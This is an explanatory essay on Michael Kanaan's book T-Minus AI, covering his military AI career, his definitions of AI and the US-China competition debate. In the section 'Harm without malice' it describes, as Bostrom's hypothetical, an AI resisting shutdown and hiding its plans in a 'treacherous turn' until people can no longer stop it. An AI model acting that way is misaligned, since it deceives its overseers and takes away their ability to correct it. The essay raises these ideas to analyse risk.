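# Michael Kanaan's T-Minus AI and artificial intelligence as a contest between nations

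## Who Michael Kanaan is and what T-Minus AI contains

Michael Kanaan is a US Air Force intelligence officer who helped lead the service's first organised work on artificial intelligence (AI). He came to the subject through intelligence analysis, in a job where a few people had far more data than they could look at. He was a captain of about thirty when BenBella Books published *T-Minus AI* in August 2020, with a subtitle that refers to a "New Pursuit of Global Power". The book explains the technology to readers without technical training, then describes what China, Russia and the democracies are doing with it.

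### From a drone sensor to the Pentagon

Kanaan went from high school in Birmingham, Michigan, to the Air Force Academy, and then to the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, which analyses foreign air and space forces. His first job was on a new sensor for Predator drones, the Airborne Cueing and Exploitation System Hyperspectral, or ACES HY. According to the biography in *Book Talk*, a notice for a 2020 event at the Washington think tank CSIS, he was officer in charge of a $75 million mission.

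A hyperspectral sensor splits light into hundreds of narrow bands, many of them in the infrared, whereas the eye sorts it into three broad ones. Every material absorbs some wavelengths and reflects others, so the sunlight it reflects has a characteristic pattern, called its spectral signature. *Detecting the Undetectable* (sUAS News, 2011), published when Raytheon won the contract to build the sensor, explained that it records shapes less sharply in exchange for this spectral detail. The detail is more useful than sharpness to someone hunting homemade bombs, since explosive powder in a courtyard may not stand out in an ordinary photograph.

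Software then compares each pixel with the signatures of known materials. One standard method, the Spectral Angle Mapper, treats the pixel's readings as a list of numbers *x* and the readings of the reference material as a list *r*, and computes the angle between them:

θ = arccos( *x*·*r* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*r*‖) )

An angle near zero means that the two share the same pattern of bands. The method compares angles rather than brightness because dimmer light lowers all the numbers together without changing the angle. It has trouble when the explosive fills only a small part of the pixel and its signature mixes with that of the surrounding soil. None of this needs machine learning, in which software is built by having it find patterns in examples. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) still use the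 Spectral Angle Mapper and three other classical methods as baselines for detecting small landmines from drones, and they note that the field has few standard tests.

The sensor produced a large amount of data. An image of a thousand by a thousand pixels holds three million readings in ordinary colour and 300 million when recorded in 300 bands. Analysts call this a data cube, with two dimensions for the ground and one for wavelength. Defense One's *Hyperspectral sensor lets drones see through camouflage, spot explosives* (2014) warned of "unwieldy data requirements" and a price of up to $6 million a sensor.

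Kanaan gave his fullest account of the work in 12 Geniuses' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence with Michael Kanaan*, a podcast interview from the end of 2020. The crew had to send the cube by satellite to the United States for processing while the aircraft was flying over the Middle East. About 16 people flew the plane, steered the camera and did the analysis, and they had to warn troops on the ground in near real time, sometimes when a convoy was only a few turns away from a bomb. Kanaan says he began to wonder how much sooner a warning could have gone out. He called the task "perfect" for anyone who knew how to frame an AI problem, because it was a huge, repetitive job of spotting patterns in which every minute of delay could lead to deaths.

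He dates this to 2011, but other evidence points to a later date. Aviation Week's *USAF's Hyperspectral Sensor—ACES HY—Is Set To Deploy Soon* gave early 2012 as the time of deployment. In *Honoring the contributions of the ACES HY sensor*, an Air Force account, Brown (2019) dates the sensor's debut at Langley Air Force Base, where analysts worked on its data, to August 2013. Kanaan also says that software matched people on ImageNet, a large database of labelled pictures, in 2011, but the breakthrough on ImageNet came in 2012, and programs matched human scores only around 2015. He probably started the job in 2011 and thought of automating it later. An early record of his thinking is C4ISRNET's *Elite 6 for GEOINT goes to UAV-based explosives detector* (2015), a report on an industry award that Kanaan, then a first lieutenant, accepted for the ACES HY team. In the remarks quoted there, he praises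 the team for getting intelligence to troops quickly and precisely but does not mention AI.

The same report allows a partial check on two figures Kanaan likes to give. He says the mission took 37 tonnes of "already weaponized" explosive material off the battlefield and received direct credit for saving 2,500 lives. C4ISRNET reports "an assessed 37 tons of illicit material". This is a weaker claim, because analysts estimated the amount and illicit material need not be a finished bomb. Brown's list of what the sensor found includes oil stills. The amount is believable, since Brown credits the sensor with finding more than 200,000 pounds of illicit material in its first two years, about 100 American tons, and 600,000 pounds by its retirement in December 2018. The figure of 2,500 lives rests on Kanaan's word. Brown writes only of "countless lives saved", and any such number depends on a guess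 about what the bombs would have done.

Kanaan tells the story as one of warnings to convoys. Brown's airmen also remember finding caches, passing on the details and watching air strikes destroy them, in one case within 45 minutes, so the sensor was a targeting tool too. In his next job, in 2015 and 2016, Kanaan headed target development for Operation Inherent Resolve, the American-led campaign against ISIS. Target development turns intelligence about people and places into files that commanders can use to approve a strike. CSIS puts the size of the enterprise at 1,800 people. "It was a difficult time," he said of it in *Michael Kanaan* (2024), a hometown profile by Downtown Publications.

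### Project Maven and how machine learning works

He then moved to the Pentagon as a staff officer for Air Force intelligence, just as the Department of Defense began working on the problem he had met in the field. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary, founded Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone video, because the military collected far more of it than analysts could watch. The team started with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, under the Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the Marine colonel Drew Cukor. Kanaan did not run Maven, but the Air Force supplied much of the labour. In *The Algorithm Age*, an early-2018 Trajectory Magazine article on AI in American intelligence, he said that more than 1,000 Air Force analysts had labelled tens of thousands of objects to train Maven's algorithms.

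Developers use labels of that kind to train machine-learning systems. Suppose the Air Force wants software that finds white trucks in drone video. A programmer could write rules for it (a pale rectangle, so many pixels long, on a road), but each rule would fail when a truck was in shade or partly hidden by a tree. With machine learning, people instead collect thousands of frames and mark the trucks in them. A program called a neural network multiplies the brightness values of a frame by a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes the results through further layers of similar arithmetic to produce a score for "truck". The weights begin as random numbers, so the first scores are worthless. A training procedure compares each score with the human label, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next frame. After very many such steps, the weights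 hold a pattern that nobody wrote down. Developers then test the network on frames from outside the training set, because it may only have memorised its examples. "Deep learning" means that the network has many layers. The chatbots of 2026 are trained by the same basic procedure, but mainly on text and with vastly more weights.

The quality of the examples limits how well the method works, and early results were modest. An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Trajectory Magazine that the algorithms the agency had acquired were right about 70 percent of the time. He thought that was pretty good but still well short of what government work needs.

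Maven has since expanded beyond its original purpose. Google's part in it caused a national controversy in 2018. Lawfare's review of a history of the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes early mishaps against Somali militants and real contributions to the defence of Ukraine. AI-assisted targeting is now central to the Pentagon's plans, according to GZERO Media's *GZERO World with Ian Bremmer Podcast* (2026), in which Manson discussed her findings. Algorithms still fail when the battlefield changes. Operators click through recommendations that they have little means of questioning, which can be a new kind of drudgery for the analysts Kanaan wanted to relieve of it.

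### "First chairperson", "co-chair", "enterprise lead"

In November 2018 the Air Force created a cross-functional team for AI, in effect a committee with members from across the service, to write an Air Force strategy and see that AI products reached airmen. That December, C4ISRNET reported that the team had 22 members at its founding and three co-chairs: Kanaan, the deputy chief technology officer Leslie Perkins, and a member of the team for multidomain command and control. Kanaan also had the separate title of "enterprise lead," which Inside Defense gives as his existing job in the intelligence branch, where he was responsible for AI and machine learning. By the time of *Exploring AI in Government*, a 2019 Accenture Federal Services podcast, he held both titles and the team had grown to 26 members.

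The book's jacket and the CSIS notice use "first chairperson", but the author's note on the publisher's page uses "co-chair", which is accurate. Kanaan was among the first to hold the chair, shared it, and did not hold it for long. AI Magazine's *Michael Kanaan* describes four years at the Pentagon as co-chair, but the team was little more than a year old when he left in January 2020 to become director of operations at the AI Accelerator, the Air Force's research and education partnership with MIT. The co-chair post did not make him the head of Air Force AI, but it gave him, as a junior officer, an unusually wide view of what the service was trying to do with AI and a hand in writing its strategy.

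In April 2024 Downtown Publications reported that Kanaan, by then a major, was deputy chief information officer at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes AI across all the armed services. He told the magazine that his main worry for the year was whether people could still tell what is real, given deepfakes and generative AI, and he called for heavy investment in education. The office used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defence, but in 2025 the Pentagon moved it down a level to report to the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts feared that this would reduce its influence, but Andrew Mapes, its acting second-in-command, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made it faster.

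### Sixteen chapters

Kanaan describes *T-Minus AI* as popular science for everyone. It has about 230 pages of text in three parts of almost equal length, and only the last is about the rivalry mentioned in the subtitle.

Part 1, "The Evolution of Intelligence: From a Bang to a Byte", begins with Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark on the power of AI and with the usual fears about the technology. The second and third chapters cover the history of the universe and of human intelligence, with a refresher on scientific notation and the power of binary numbers. (Each added binary digit doubles the number of values a machine can represent, so ten digits give 1,024 values and twenty give more than a million.) The fourth chapter covers Alan Turing and the breaking of the German Enigma cipher, and the fifth covers programming languages. The sixth compares brains with computers and discusses consciousness.

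Part 2 covers present-day computing. Its opening chapter, "Games Matter", is the longest in the book at 26 pages and centres on Deep Blue's chess match against Garry Kasparov and AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. The two matches make a good introduction to machine learning because Deep Blue won in 1997 mostly by searching through millions of positions and scoring them with rules that people had tuned, whereas AlphaGo, in 2016, had learned much of its judgement from examples of play. Chapters on data and on neural networks follow, then eight pages on bias, then a chapter on the shift "From Robots to Bots". Kanaan also describes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist abuse within hours of its launch in 2016.

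Part 3, "The Sovereign State of AI", opens with "Moments That Awaken Nations" and then covers China, Russia and the democracies. The chapter on the democracies is the longest of these, with 24 pages compared with 20 for China and 10 for Russia. It surveys American, European, British, French and Canadian policy. By Kanaan's count in 2020, fewer than 30 of the world's 195 countries had an AI strategy or initiative. The short last chapter is titled "A Computer's Conclusion".

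Two favourable independent reviews appeared soon after publication. Jacob Choi, an Australian Army staff officer working on AI, wrote in Grounded Curiosity that the book was for a national-security audience that often hears about AI but knows little about it. He thought Part 3 was the most important for these readers, even those who had not grasped the basics, and called the early chapters on human history a "divergence". He thought junior leaders would gain a common vocabulary, ideas about future war and names worth following. He also recommended the book because he expected the American defence community to read it and be guided by its ideas, a reason that would hold even if Kanaan were wrong.

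The technology magazine GCN reviewed the book with government officials in mind. The review, which Route Fifty carries as *Do you really understand AI?*, begins with the complaint that too many decision-makers lack even a basic understanding of machine learning. The reviewer liked the long lead-in that Choi considered a detour, finding it useful once Kanaan reached neural networks and bias, and called the book "a very good place to start" for a layman.

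The jacket copy is advertising and is more emphatic, describing a race that has become a sprint and calling the book "fascinating and crucially well-timed". The publisher also lists a National Indie Excellence Award and an Axiom gold medal for business books, both from 2021, along with three finalist places or honourable mentions. Authors or publishers pay to enter most of these contests, and the Goodreads list, on which the book was a finalist, is based on votes by the site's users. These honours suggest that the book is readable and found an audience. Neither Choi nor the GCN reviewer checked Kanaan's claims about China, Russia or the dangers of AI against other evidence.

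## What Kanaan means by AI and where he sees the danger

Kanaan thinks the word "intelligence" confuses the public argument about AI, because people hear it, imagine a mind, and then worry about what that mind wants. His own definitions don't involve minds. He gave them most fully in 2021 on Pondering AI, a podcast hosted by Kimberly Nevala of the software company SAS.

### From the abacus to the AI agent

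He said there that intelligence is "something doing something for a purpose" and that learning is change over time in response to inputs, which for a machine means data. He described AI as software that analyses data and makes predictions "without any overall guidance from us", a phrase he had already used on 12 Geniuses at the end of 2020. The word "overall" is too strong. The software can work without step-by-step instructions, but people still choose the task, the data and often the labels.

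He wanted this to replace the usual business definition of AI, which is the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. He granted that the usual definition is correct in its way, but called it "a rolling definition". An abacus did sums that people had previously done in their heads, so by that standard it was once AI, and so were the TI-83 school calculator and Excel. Each stopped counting as AI once people were used to it. In Kanaan's view, this leads organisations to dismiss useful software as "not real AI" and miss what it could do for them. He also disliked the definition's comparison with people, because it encourages everyone to picture something human inside the machine.

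His replacement definition excludes the abacus, which predicts nothing, but it includes much else. Excel, for example, can analyse ten years of sales figures and predict next year's by fitting a straight line and extending it. Kanaan would probably not mind, since he said that the technique makes no difference. His definition is at least stable, since software that met it in 2021 still meets it now.

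Two of his examples are thermostats. An ordinary one compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. Kanaan credits it with "a unit of intelligence" because it does something for a purpose, but it does not learn, since it works the same way on its thousandth day as on its first. His Nest thermostat had learned that he liked 67 degrees Fahrenheit and that, before the pandemic, he was out from eight until five. It has both intelligence and learning, and because it uses past days to anticipate the next one, it is also AI by his definition.

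Kanaan's definition is harder to apply to an AI agent of 2026. Asked to fix a fault in a program, the agent reads the files, drafts a plan, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. It clearly does something for a purpose. Whether it learns is less clear, because the weights it acquired in training usually stay fixed while it works, though each step depends on what it has just read. It also predicts, in the narrow sense that the language model inside it predicts the next piece of text. But "makes predictions" leaves out something important: the agent acts on its predictions, for example by deleting a file or sending an email. The definition suits software that gives its prediction to a person, like the bank's fraud alert in Kanaan's example, because the person can ignore a bad prediction before it does any harm.

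### Intelligence without consciousness

His view of the danger follows from these definitions. Written out, the argument is:

1. A machine can be intelligent without being conscious.
2. A machine would have to be conscious to intend harm.
3. So the danger lies in the uses that people choose for machines.

Kanaan never states the middle step of his argument, that hostile intent goes with consciousness, but he implied it in 2021. He told Nevala that they had got consciousness and "evil-minded machine intent" out of the way and could turn to the real concerns, though he had discussed only consciousness up to then.

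Kanaan argued that people assume intelligence and consciousness always go together because, until recently, every intelligent thing they knew of was a conscious animal. To show how readily they assume it, he said that a child will not talk to a round lump of brown plastic but will talk to the same lump once it has eyes and ears, as with Mr. Potato Head. Scientists also have no agreed account of how a brain produces consciousness. He concluded that people should set aside the question of consciousness and look at what machines can do.

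Philosophers of mind often make the same distinction between intelligence and consciousness. In a 2019 interview that Commonweal quotes, David Chalmers described intelligence as a matter of behaviour, of finding the right means to an end, and consciousness as what it feels like to have an experience. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, plots the two on separate axes, so a system can increase in one without increasing in the other.

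Kanaan states the conclusion more firmly on some occasions than on others. According to the review carried by Route Fifty, the book says only that there is no "unavoidable endgame" in which AI devastates humanity, and that people and their uses of machines are the main concern. Almost everyone who worries about AI could accept the first half, since people give warnings about dangers they think can be avoided. In February 2020 he told the US Army's podcast The Convergence, in *The Language of AI with Michael Kanaan* (2020), that what people do with AI is "the real question". He went further at the end of that year, when the host of 12 Geniuses raised the fear that AI would take over the world. Kanaan said he "highly" doubted that we would ever get there, and that with a fire at the door he was not going to worry about the lighting. He added that even if AI stopped improving, what already existed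 would affect people for decades.

In 2021 Kanaan complained that people concerned with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something close to it) and people building current systems had stopped talking to each other. He said the first group saw no point in discussing today's products, and the second was too busy with immediate work to think ten years ahead. He wanted each group to listen to the other. That is good advice, but it fits poorly with what he had just told the audience, that machine intent was nothing to worry about.

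### Harm without malice

The unstated step in Kanaan's argument is flawed, because a machine can cause harm without intending to. It only needs a goal that differs from what people want and enough ability to pursue it. Researchers call it misalignment when an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, shared Kanaan's dislike of treating machines as people but drew a very different lesson from it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. There is therefore no reason to expect either human spite or human decency from a machine. He added that some intermediate aims help with almost every goal. For example, a system cannot finish counting sand if it is switched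 off, so a capable enough system has a reason to prevent that, even if it places no value on its own survival.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by being useful, so it answers questions well and earns money. Its behaviour improves as it grows more capable, and everyone relaxes. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would meet the goal more fully. If people could still stop it, it has a reason to hide the plan until they cannot. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". This is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on testing, because a safe system and an unsafe one would both behave well in the early stages.

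Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the danger comes from how engineers build AI. They specify an objective and build a machine that is good at achieving it. He told the Carnegie Council in 2020 that King Midas got precisely what he asked for and starved. He also said that chess programs have never tried to bribe the referee only because they are too stupid to think of it. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he proposes building machines that are uncertain what the true objective is, which he expects to be more deferential and easier to control. In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that VanRullen quotes, Russell argues that if an analyst reads some code and finds that running it will destroy humanity, learning that the code will also be conscious would not change the prediction.

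Kanaan's own example of a thermostat illustrates the point on a small scale. A thermostat mounted above a radiator will keep that patch of wall at 67 degrees while the bedrooms stay cold. By his definition, it has a purpose but no consciousness, and the purpose is slightly wrong. By allowing that unconscious things can have purposes, Kanaan has already granted most of what Bostrom and Russell need for their argument.

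Kanaan's argument deals only with misuse. VanRullen distinguishes misuse by people from misalignment, which comes from the system itself. Kanaan could rightly answer that a badly chosen objective is a human mistake, so people are still the problem. But that stretches "uses" to cover design errors nobody has noticed, and the rules about use that he asks for would not catch them.

VanRullen describes two ways consciousness might still matter indirectly. A conscious machine might feel empathy and so be safer, or the most advanced abilities might require consciousness. The second possibility would support Kanaan's position a little, since unconscious machines would never become capable enough to be dangerous. But VanRullen expects that companies racing for those abilities would then make their machines conscious, perhaps without meaning to.

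Kanaan's doubt about a takeover was defensible in 2020, when Russell too thought that major problems stood between the AI of the time and human-level intelligence. But that doubt, like Russell's remark about chess programs, rests on the limits of the machines, so it weakens as models improve. Even in 2020, Kanaan was wrong to set machine intent aside because machines are not conscious.

### The same technique for good and ill

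The harms Kanaan does stress come from what he calls dual use, where the same technique can serve both good and harmful ends. His favourite example, in both 2020 and 2021, is the deepfake, a fabricated but realistic video or image. He said that the techniques behind deepfakes are also the best available for finding breast cancer in mammograms. This overstates the overlap, because a deepfake program produces images while a mammogram program classifies them as suspicious or clear. But both are deep neural networks trained on large collections of images, and progress on one often helps the other. His point still holds, because banning the underlying method would also mean losing the programs that read mammograms.

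He also pointed to research on AI that plays games. In reinforcement learning, a program plays a game over and over, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. By 2020 researchers were openly publishing such work on StarCraft II and Dota 2, in which players command forces in real time and cannot see most of what the enemy is doing. In 2019 Kanaan told Accenture Federal Services that games were the most exciting thing in AI. By the end of 2020 he was describing StarCraft II and Dota 2 as war games and asking whether anyone should control the research. Moving from games to the battlefield is harder than he makes it sound, because a game has fixed rules and a clear score, and can be replayed any number of times.

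Kanaan worries most about how easily people can get access to AI. He said in 2021 that to misuse nuclear physics in the 1940s, someone would have had to get into the site under the University of Chicago where the first chain reaction took place, or find fissile material. AI research is open, and anyone can copy the results. He stressed that he was comparing the processes, not the weapons. He wanted governments to leave research free and regulate use, though he admitted this would be very hard. He did not think developers could excuse themselves by saying they had built something for another purpose.

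Kanaan's contrast between AI and nuclear material has since become less sharp, because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count and restrict. His description is still accurate for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because no one can take the file back once it is public.

Russell shares Kanaan's worry about the harm people could do with AI, in addition to his own about misalignment. He told the Carnegie Council that he keeps autonomous weapons separate from his fears about control because such weapons don't need to be clever. They are dangerous because nobody has to press a button for each killing, so one small group could launch a million of them.

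### Tay and the question of whose data

Kanaan likes to call AI a mirror, and his main example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to write like a 19-year-old American woman and to learn from the people who wrote to it. Tay began by saying that humans were "really cool", but it picked up racist abuse from Twitter users. On 12 Geniuses, Kanaan called the episode a mirror of "exactly who we were" and a canary in the coal mine, and he gave Microsoft credit for shutting Tay down quickly.

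This understates Microsoft's responsibility. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* accepts that Tay was a mirror of sorts but treats its failures as design flaws, and cites Caroline Sinders's view that a bot people can teach to be racist is badly designed. Microsoft decided that Tay would learn from strangers and released it without adequate protection against hostile ones. Tay reflected the people who wrote to it most, many of whom were trying to break it, rather than "who we were".

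Kanaan has a test for whether a system's data are broad enough for the people it affects. In 2021 he asked listeners to imagine a graph with the data behind a system on the vertical axis and the number of people it affects on the horizontal axis. He calls the data the system's "world view" because data are to a machine what experience is to a person. A voice assistant such as Alexa reaches millions of homes, so data only from white men in the South, or only from northern California, would be far too narrow. For a police department's face-recognition software, he would ask whether the data include the people of that town or only people with pictures of themselves online. Anyone missing from the data, he said in 2020, is "an anomaly", and the system will not serve them.

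The mismatch can hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose 95 percent of the faces used to build and check a system come from group A and 5 percent from group B, and the system errs on 1 percent of A and 20 percent of B. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 percent, which looks excellent. In a town where the groups are equal in size, the rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 10.5 percent, and nearly all the mistakes involve people in group B.

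Kanaan offers the graph as a way to start a conversation, and it is useful for that. It has no units and no line between fair and unfair. It also shows how many people a system affects but not how badly. A police system may affect few people, but a wrong match can put one of them in a cell. Data can also represent everyone and still serve a bad purpose. A government that watches a minority, as Kanaan says China's does, would want that minority well represented in its data.

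### "Explainability"

Kanaan told Pondering AI that he dislikes the word "explainable", though he might "get a little shellacked" for saying so. Many critics of AI want explainable systems because, they say, nobody can tell how a neural network reaches its answers. Kanaan thinks the word treats the machine as a person who can account for itself, which even people do poorly. If Nevala were asked how she knows that the thing in front of her is a microphone, she would say after ten minutes' thought that she has seen many microphones and many things that are not microphones. He said an AI that could talk would probably give the same answer. He would rather talk about responsibility, traceability, reliability and control, and above all about fairness and representativeness.

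Today's chatbots support part of Kanaan's case. A chatbot can explain its answer fluently, but the explanation may not match how it computed the answer.

Nevala said in her question to him that she saw explainability as one tool among several and thought people relied on it too heavily. She described it as a set of techniques for approximating an algorithm's internal logic. On that description, the machine does not have to produce an explanation, because engineers can examine it from outside. To test software that finds trucks in drone video, for example, they can cover one patch of a frame at a time and record how far the score for "truck" falls. If it falls most when they cover the road, the network has learned to find roads, and it will miss a truck parked in a field. Representative data might not reveal this, because most trucks are on roads.

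## Why Kanaan says nations compete over AI

Kanaan dates the contest to the summer of 2017. In July, China's State Council published a national plan for AI. On 1 September, Vladimir Putin said on Russian television that AI was the future of humankind and that whoever led in it would rule the world. In the book's opening scene, Kanaan's general texts him to look up the remark, and Kanaan thinks Putin is right.

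Kanaan makes both statements sound more competitive than the originals. He writes that China intends to be "the sole leader" in AI by 2030. The plan aims for world-leading levels by that year and for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation, which is ambitious but leaves room for others near the top. Putin was speaking to students on the first day of the school year, and the Associated Press reported that he also called a monopoly on AI undesirable and promised that Russia would share its knowledge. Kanaan took the remark as a message to other statesmen, which it may well have been, but he left out these less competitive comments. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard study group's paper on military AI, still quotes the short version of Putin's remark at the top.

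### Chess, Go and Sputnik

A "Sputnik moment" is a rival's visible technical feat that shocks a country into a national effort. Kanaan told the technology site VentureBeat in 2020 that the rocket frightened Americans in 1957, though people now remember the satellite. He said the rocket could carry a weapon to a country that had thought itself out of reach. The history supports him. The Soviet Union had tested the same type of rocket as a missile that August and announced it, but the American public became frightened only when a satellite was passing overhead.

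Kanaan thinks China and Russia have already had their wake-up calls about AI, each when a computer won at a game the country prized. For China it was AlphaGo's win at Go, and for Russia it was Deep Blue's win at chess. America has had no equivalent, and he does not want it to wait for one. He said the country has answered the call in time of need three or four times, too few to make the pattern Americans like to claim, and that the next shock might bring the country "to our knees".

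The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS had already likened AI to the space race in a sponsored article in 2017, and Kai-Fu Lee (2018) called a chapter of *AI superpowers* "China's Sputnik moment". The timing fits fairly well for China. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean, in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, two months before China's national AI plan. But officials do not write such a plan in two months, and China's Internet+ programme of 2015 had already listed AI as a priority, so the matches probably sped up work that was under way. The claim fails for Russia because it adopted its national AI strategy in 2019, 22 years after Deep Blue's win, which is too late for a reaction to a shock.

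America acted before any shock arrived. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Kanaan had praised to VentureBeat, warned that the country would probably lose its lead to China within a decade if it did nothing. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

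Kanaan had called for a different response. In 2019 he told Accenture Federal Services that the model for today was the National Defense Education Act of 1958. Congress passed that act in response to Sputnik, funding student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. After R1, the loudest demand was for fewer rules. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said R1 showed that President Trump had been right to cancel Biden's order on AI safety, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history of the idea.

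Kanaan leaves out a less admirable consequence of Sputnik. American politicians warned of a "missile gap" for the next few years, until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. Fear may well lead a country to put money into schools, but it also makes the country easy to mislead about how far ahead its rival is.

### "Race" and "pursuit of power"

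When VentureBeat asked Kanaan about an arms race with Russia, he said that he had deliberately kept the word "race" out of the title and written of a pursuit of power, though the book's jacket advertises a race. He didn't explain the difference, but a race ends with a winner, while states gain and lose power indefinitely. A country can also gain power by getting others to depend on its networks, without being first to invent anything. This idea of a pursuit of power fits what he says about China, but it is hard to square with the book's references to "an unmistakable race" and a "full sprint", or with his agreement with Putin that the leader in AI will rule the world.

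Calling the competition over AI a "race" may change what people do. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated talk of a race as a separate risk from an actual race, because either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021) tested whether military spending on AI is literally an arms race. Scholars usually identify an arms race by abnormal growth in military budgets. On the definition he used, normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year and an arms race means more than 10. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget of more than $700 billion. Spending has risen quickly since. Mishra and colleagues cite an estimate that militaries worldwide spent $9.2 billion on AI in 2023 and will spend $38.8 billion in 2028, which is growth of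 about 33 percent a year. But the test applies to the whole military budget. If AI makes up 1 percent of a budget, the share Scharre gave in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, then growth of a third in AI spending adds only about a third of one percent to the total.

He did find a danger in what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. If one military lets machines decide faster than people can, its rival feels pressure to do the same, and both end up with less control over a war. Haste also leads to skipped tests. When the Pentagon was developing the V-22 Osprey aircraft, it had no foreign competitor close behind, but schedule pressure still led it to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

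The sharpest recent criticism is of the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a 2025 paper, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". An article in Transformer, which draws on joint work with him, gives some of the evidence. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions general or superhuman AI and aims to get existing AI into every industry. China's five-year plan of March 2026 commits the government only to "explore" paths to general AI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project.

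This does little to weaken Kanaan's argument, because he doubted that superhuman AI would come and was not writing about it. If anything, a China that concentrates on using AI everywhere is close to the one he described. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country can try to keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

The best case for competing hard comes from people who expect much more powerful AI than Kanaan did. They argue that such AI could give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that China will keep working on it whether or not America slows down. On this view, even a tie would be unsafe, so democracies need a lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that if China had equally good AI, it could put more talent and money into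 military uses and draw on its large industrial base. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead would also help with safety, because the country in front could use some of its lead to make its systems safe.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that Aschenbrenner assumes a lot. China might attack rather than watch America pull ahead, and an American monopoly could serve a dictator at home. Their most important objection seems to be that the plan depends on Washington wanting to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration wants to. The fear that justifies the race also makes it hard to slow down later, and the lead may be small. A January 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts China behind the United States, but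 not by years.

### Digital authoritarianism

Kanaan's argument about China concerns digital authoritarianism, a government's use of digital technology to watch, steer and repress people, at home or through exports. It has three premises:

1. More data makes better AI, and better AI attracts users, who supply more data.
2. An authoritarian state can collect more data than a democracy.
3. By exporting its systems, often with loans attached, China spreads its methods and gains experience that improves them.

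Kanaan told VentureBeat that digital authoritarianism "works well" in practice. He said on 12 Geniuses that China had one camera for every three people and a single app for ordering food, finding a dog walker and talking privately to relatives. He acknowledged that such apps had made people's lives better.

On the same programme he insisted on distinguishing the Chinese Communist Party, which "does bad with AI", from Chinese citizens, who do not. The distinction is useful because a quarrel with a government can easily turn into suspicion of everyone from the country. But he failed to keep to it a few minutes later, when he said that the idea of human dignity is "wildly different between these two cultures".

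One of Kanaan's better-supported claims is that Chinese companies, Huawei above all, supply technology to 63 countries, 36 of which have joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of loans and infrastructure building abroad. Both figures match *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, a 2019 index that Steven Feldstein compiled for the Carnegie Endowment. But Feldstein also found surveillance technology from American companies in 32 countries. About half of liberal democracies used AI surveillance, compared with a little over a third of closed autocracies. The index recorded where the technology was in use and did not try to separate ordinary policing from repression. Kanaan's selection of figures makes the trade look more Chinese and more sinister than the index does.

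He also said that China was holding back $5 billion for a Kenyan railway to make Kenya accept more of its AI tools. He gave no source, and press reports at the time mostly attributed the lenders' hesitation to doubts that the line would be profitable. Kanaan also mentioned China's "social credit systems". Vincent Brussee, who studied them for the German institute MERICS, found a patchwork of blacklists and company records, much of it low-tech, with no single score for each citizen. The persecution of the Uyghurs, which Kanaan rightly stresses, is far better evidence of what the party does with cameras and data.

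To explain why exports matter, Kanaan cites the Stamp Act of 1765, under which Britain made its American colonies print most documents on paper produced in London. In the book's only italicized passage, he writes that China's plan to build 5G networks for countries with no alternative is "not entirely different". The cases are alike in that a foreign power controls the material on which a society keeps its records. The comparison works less well for consent, because Parliament imposed the stamps by law on people who had no vote in it, whereas Kenya's government signs contracts. The argument also applies to any dominant supplier, including the United States. Transformer quotes Sacks as saying that America wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack".

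### Data or computing power

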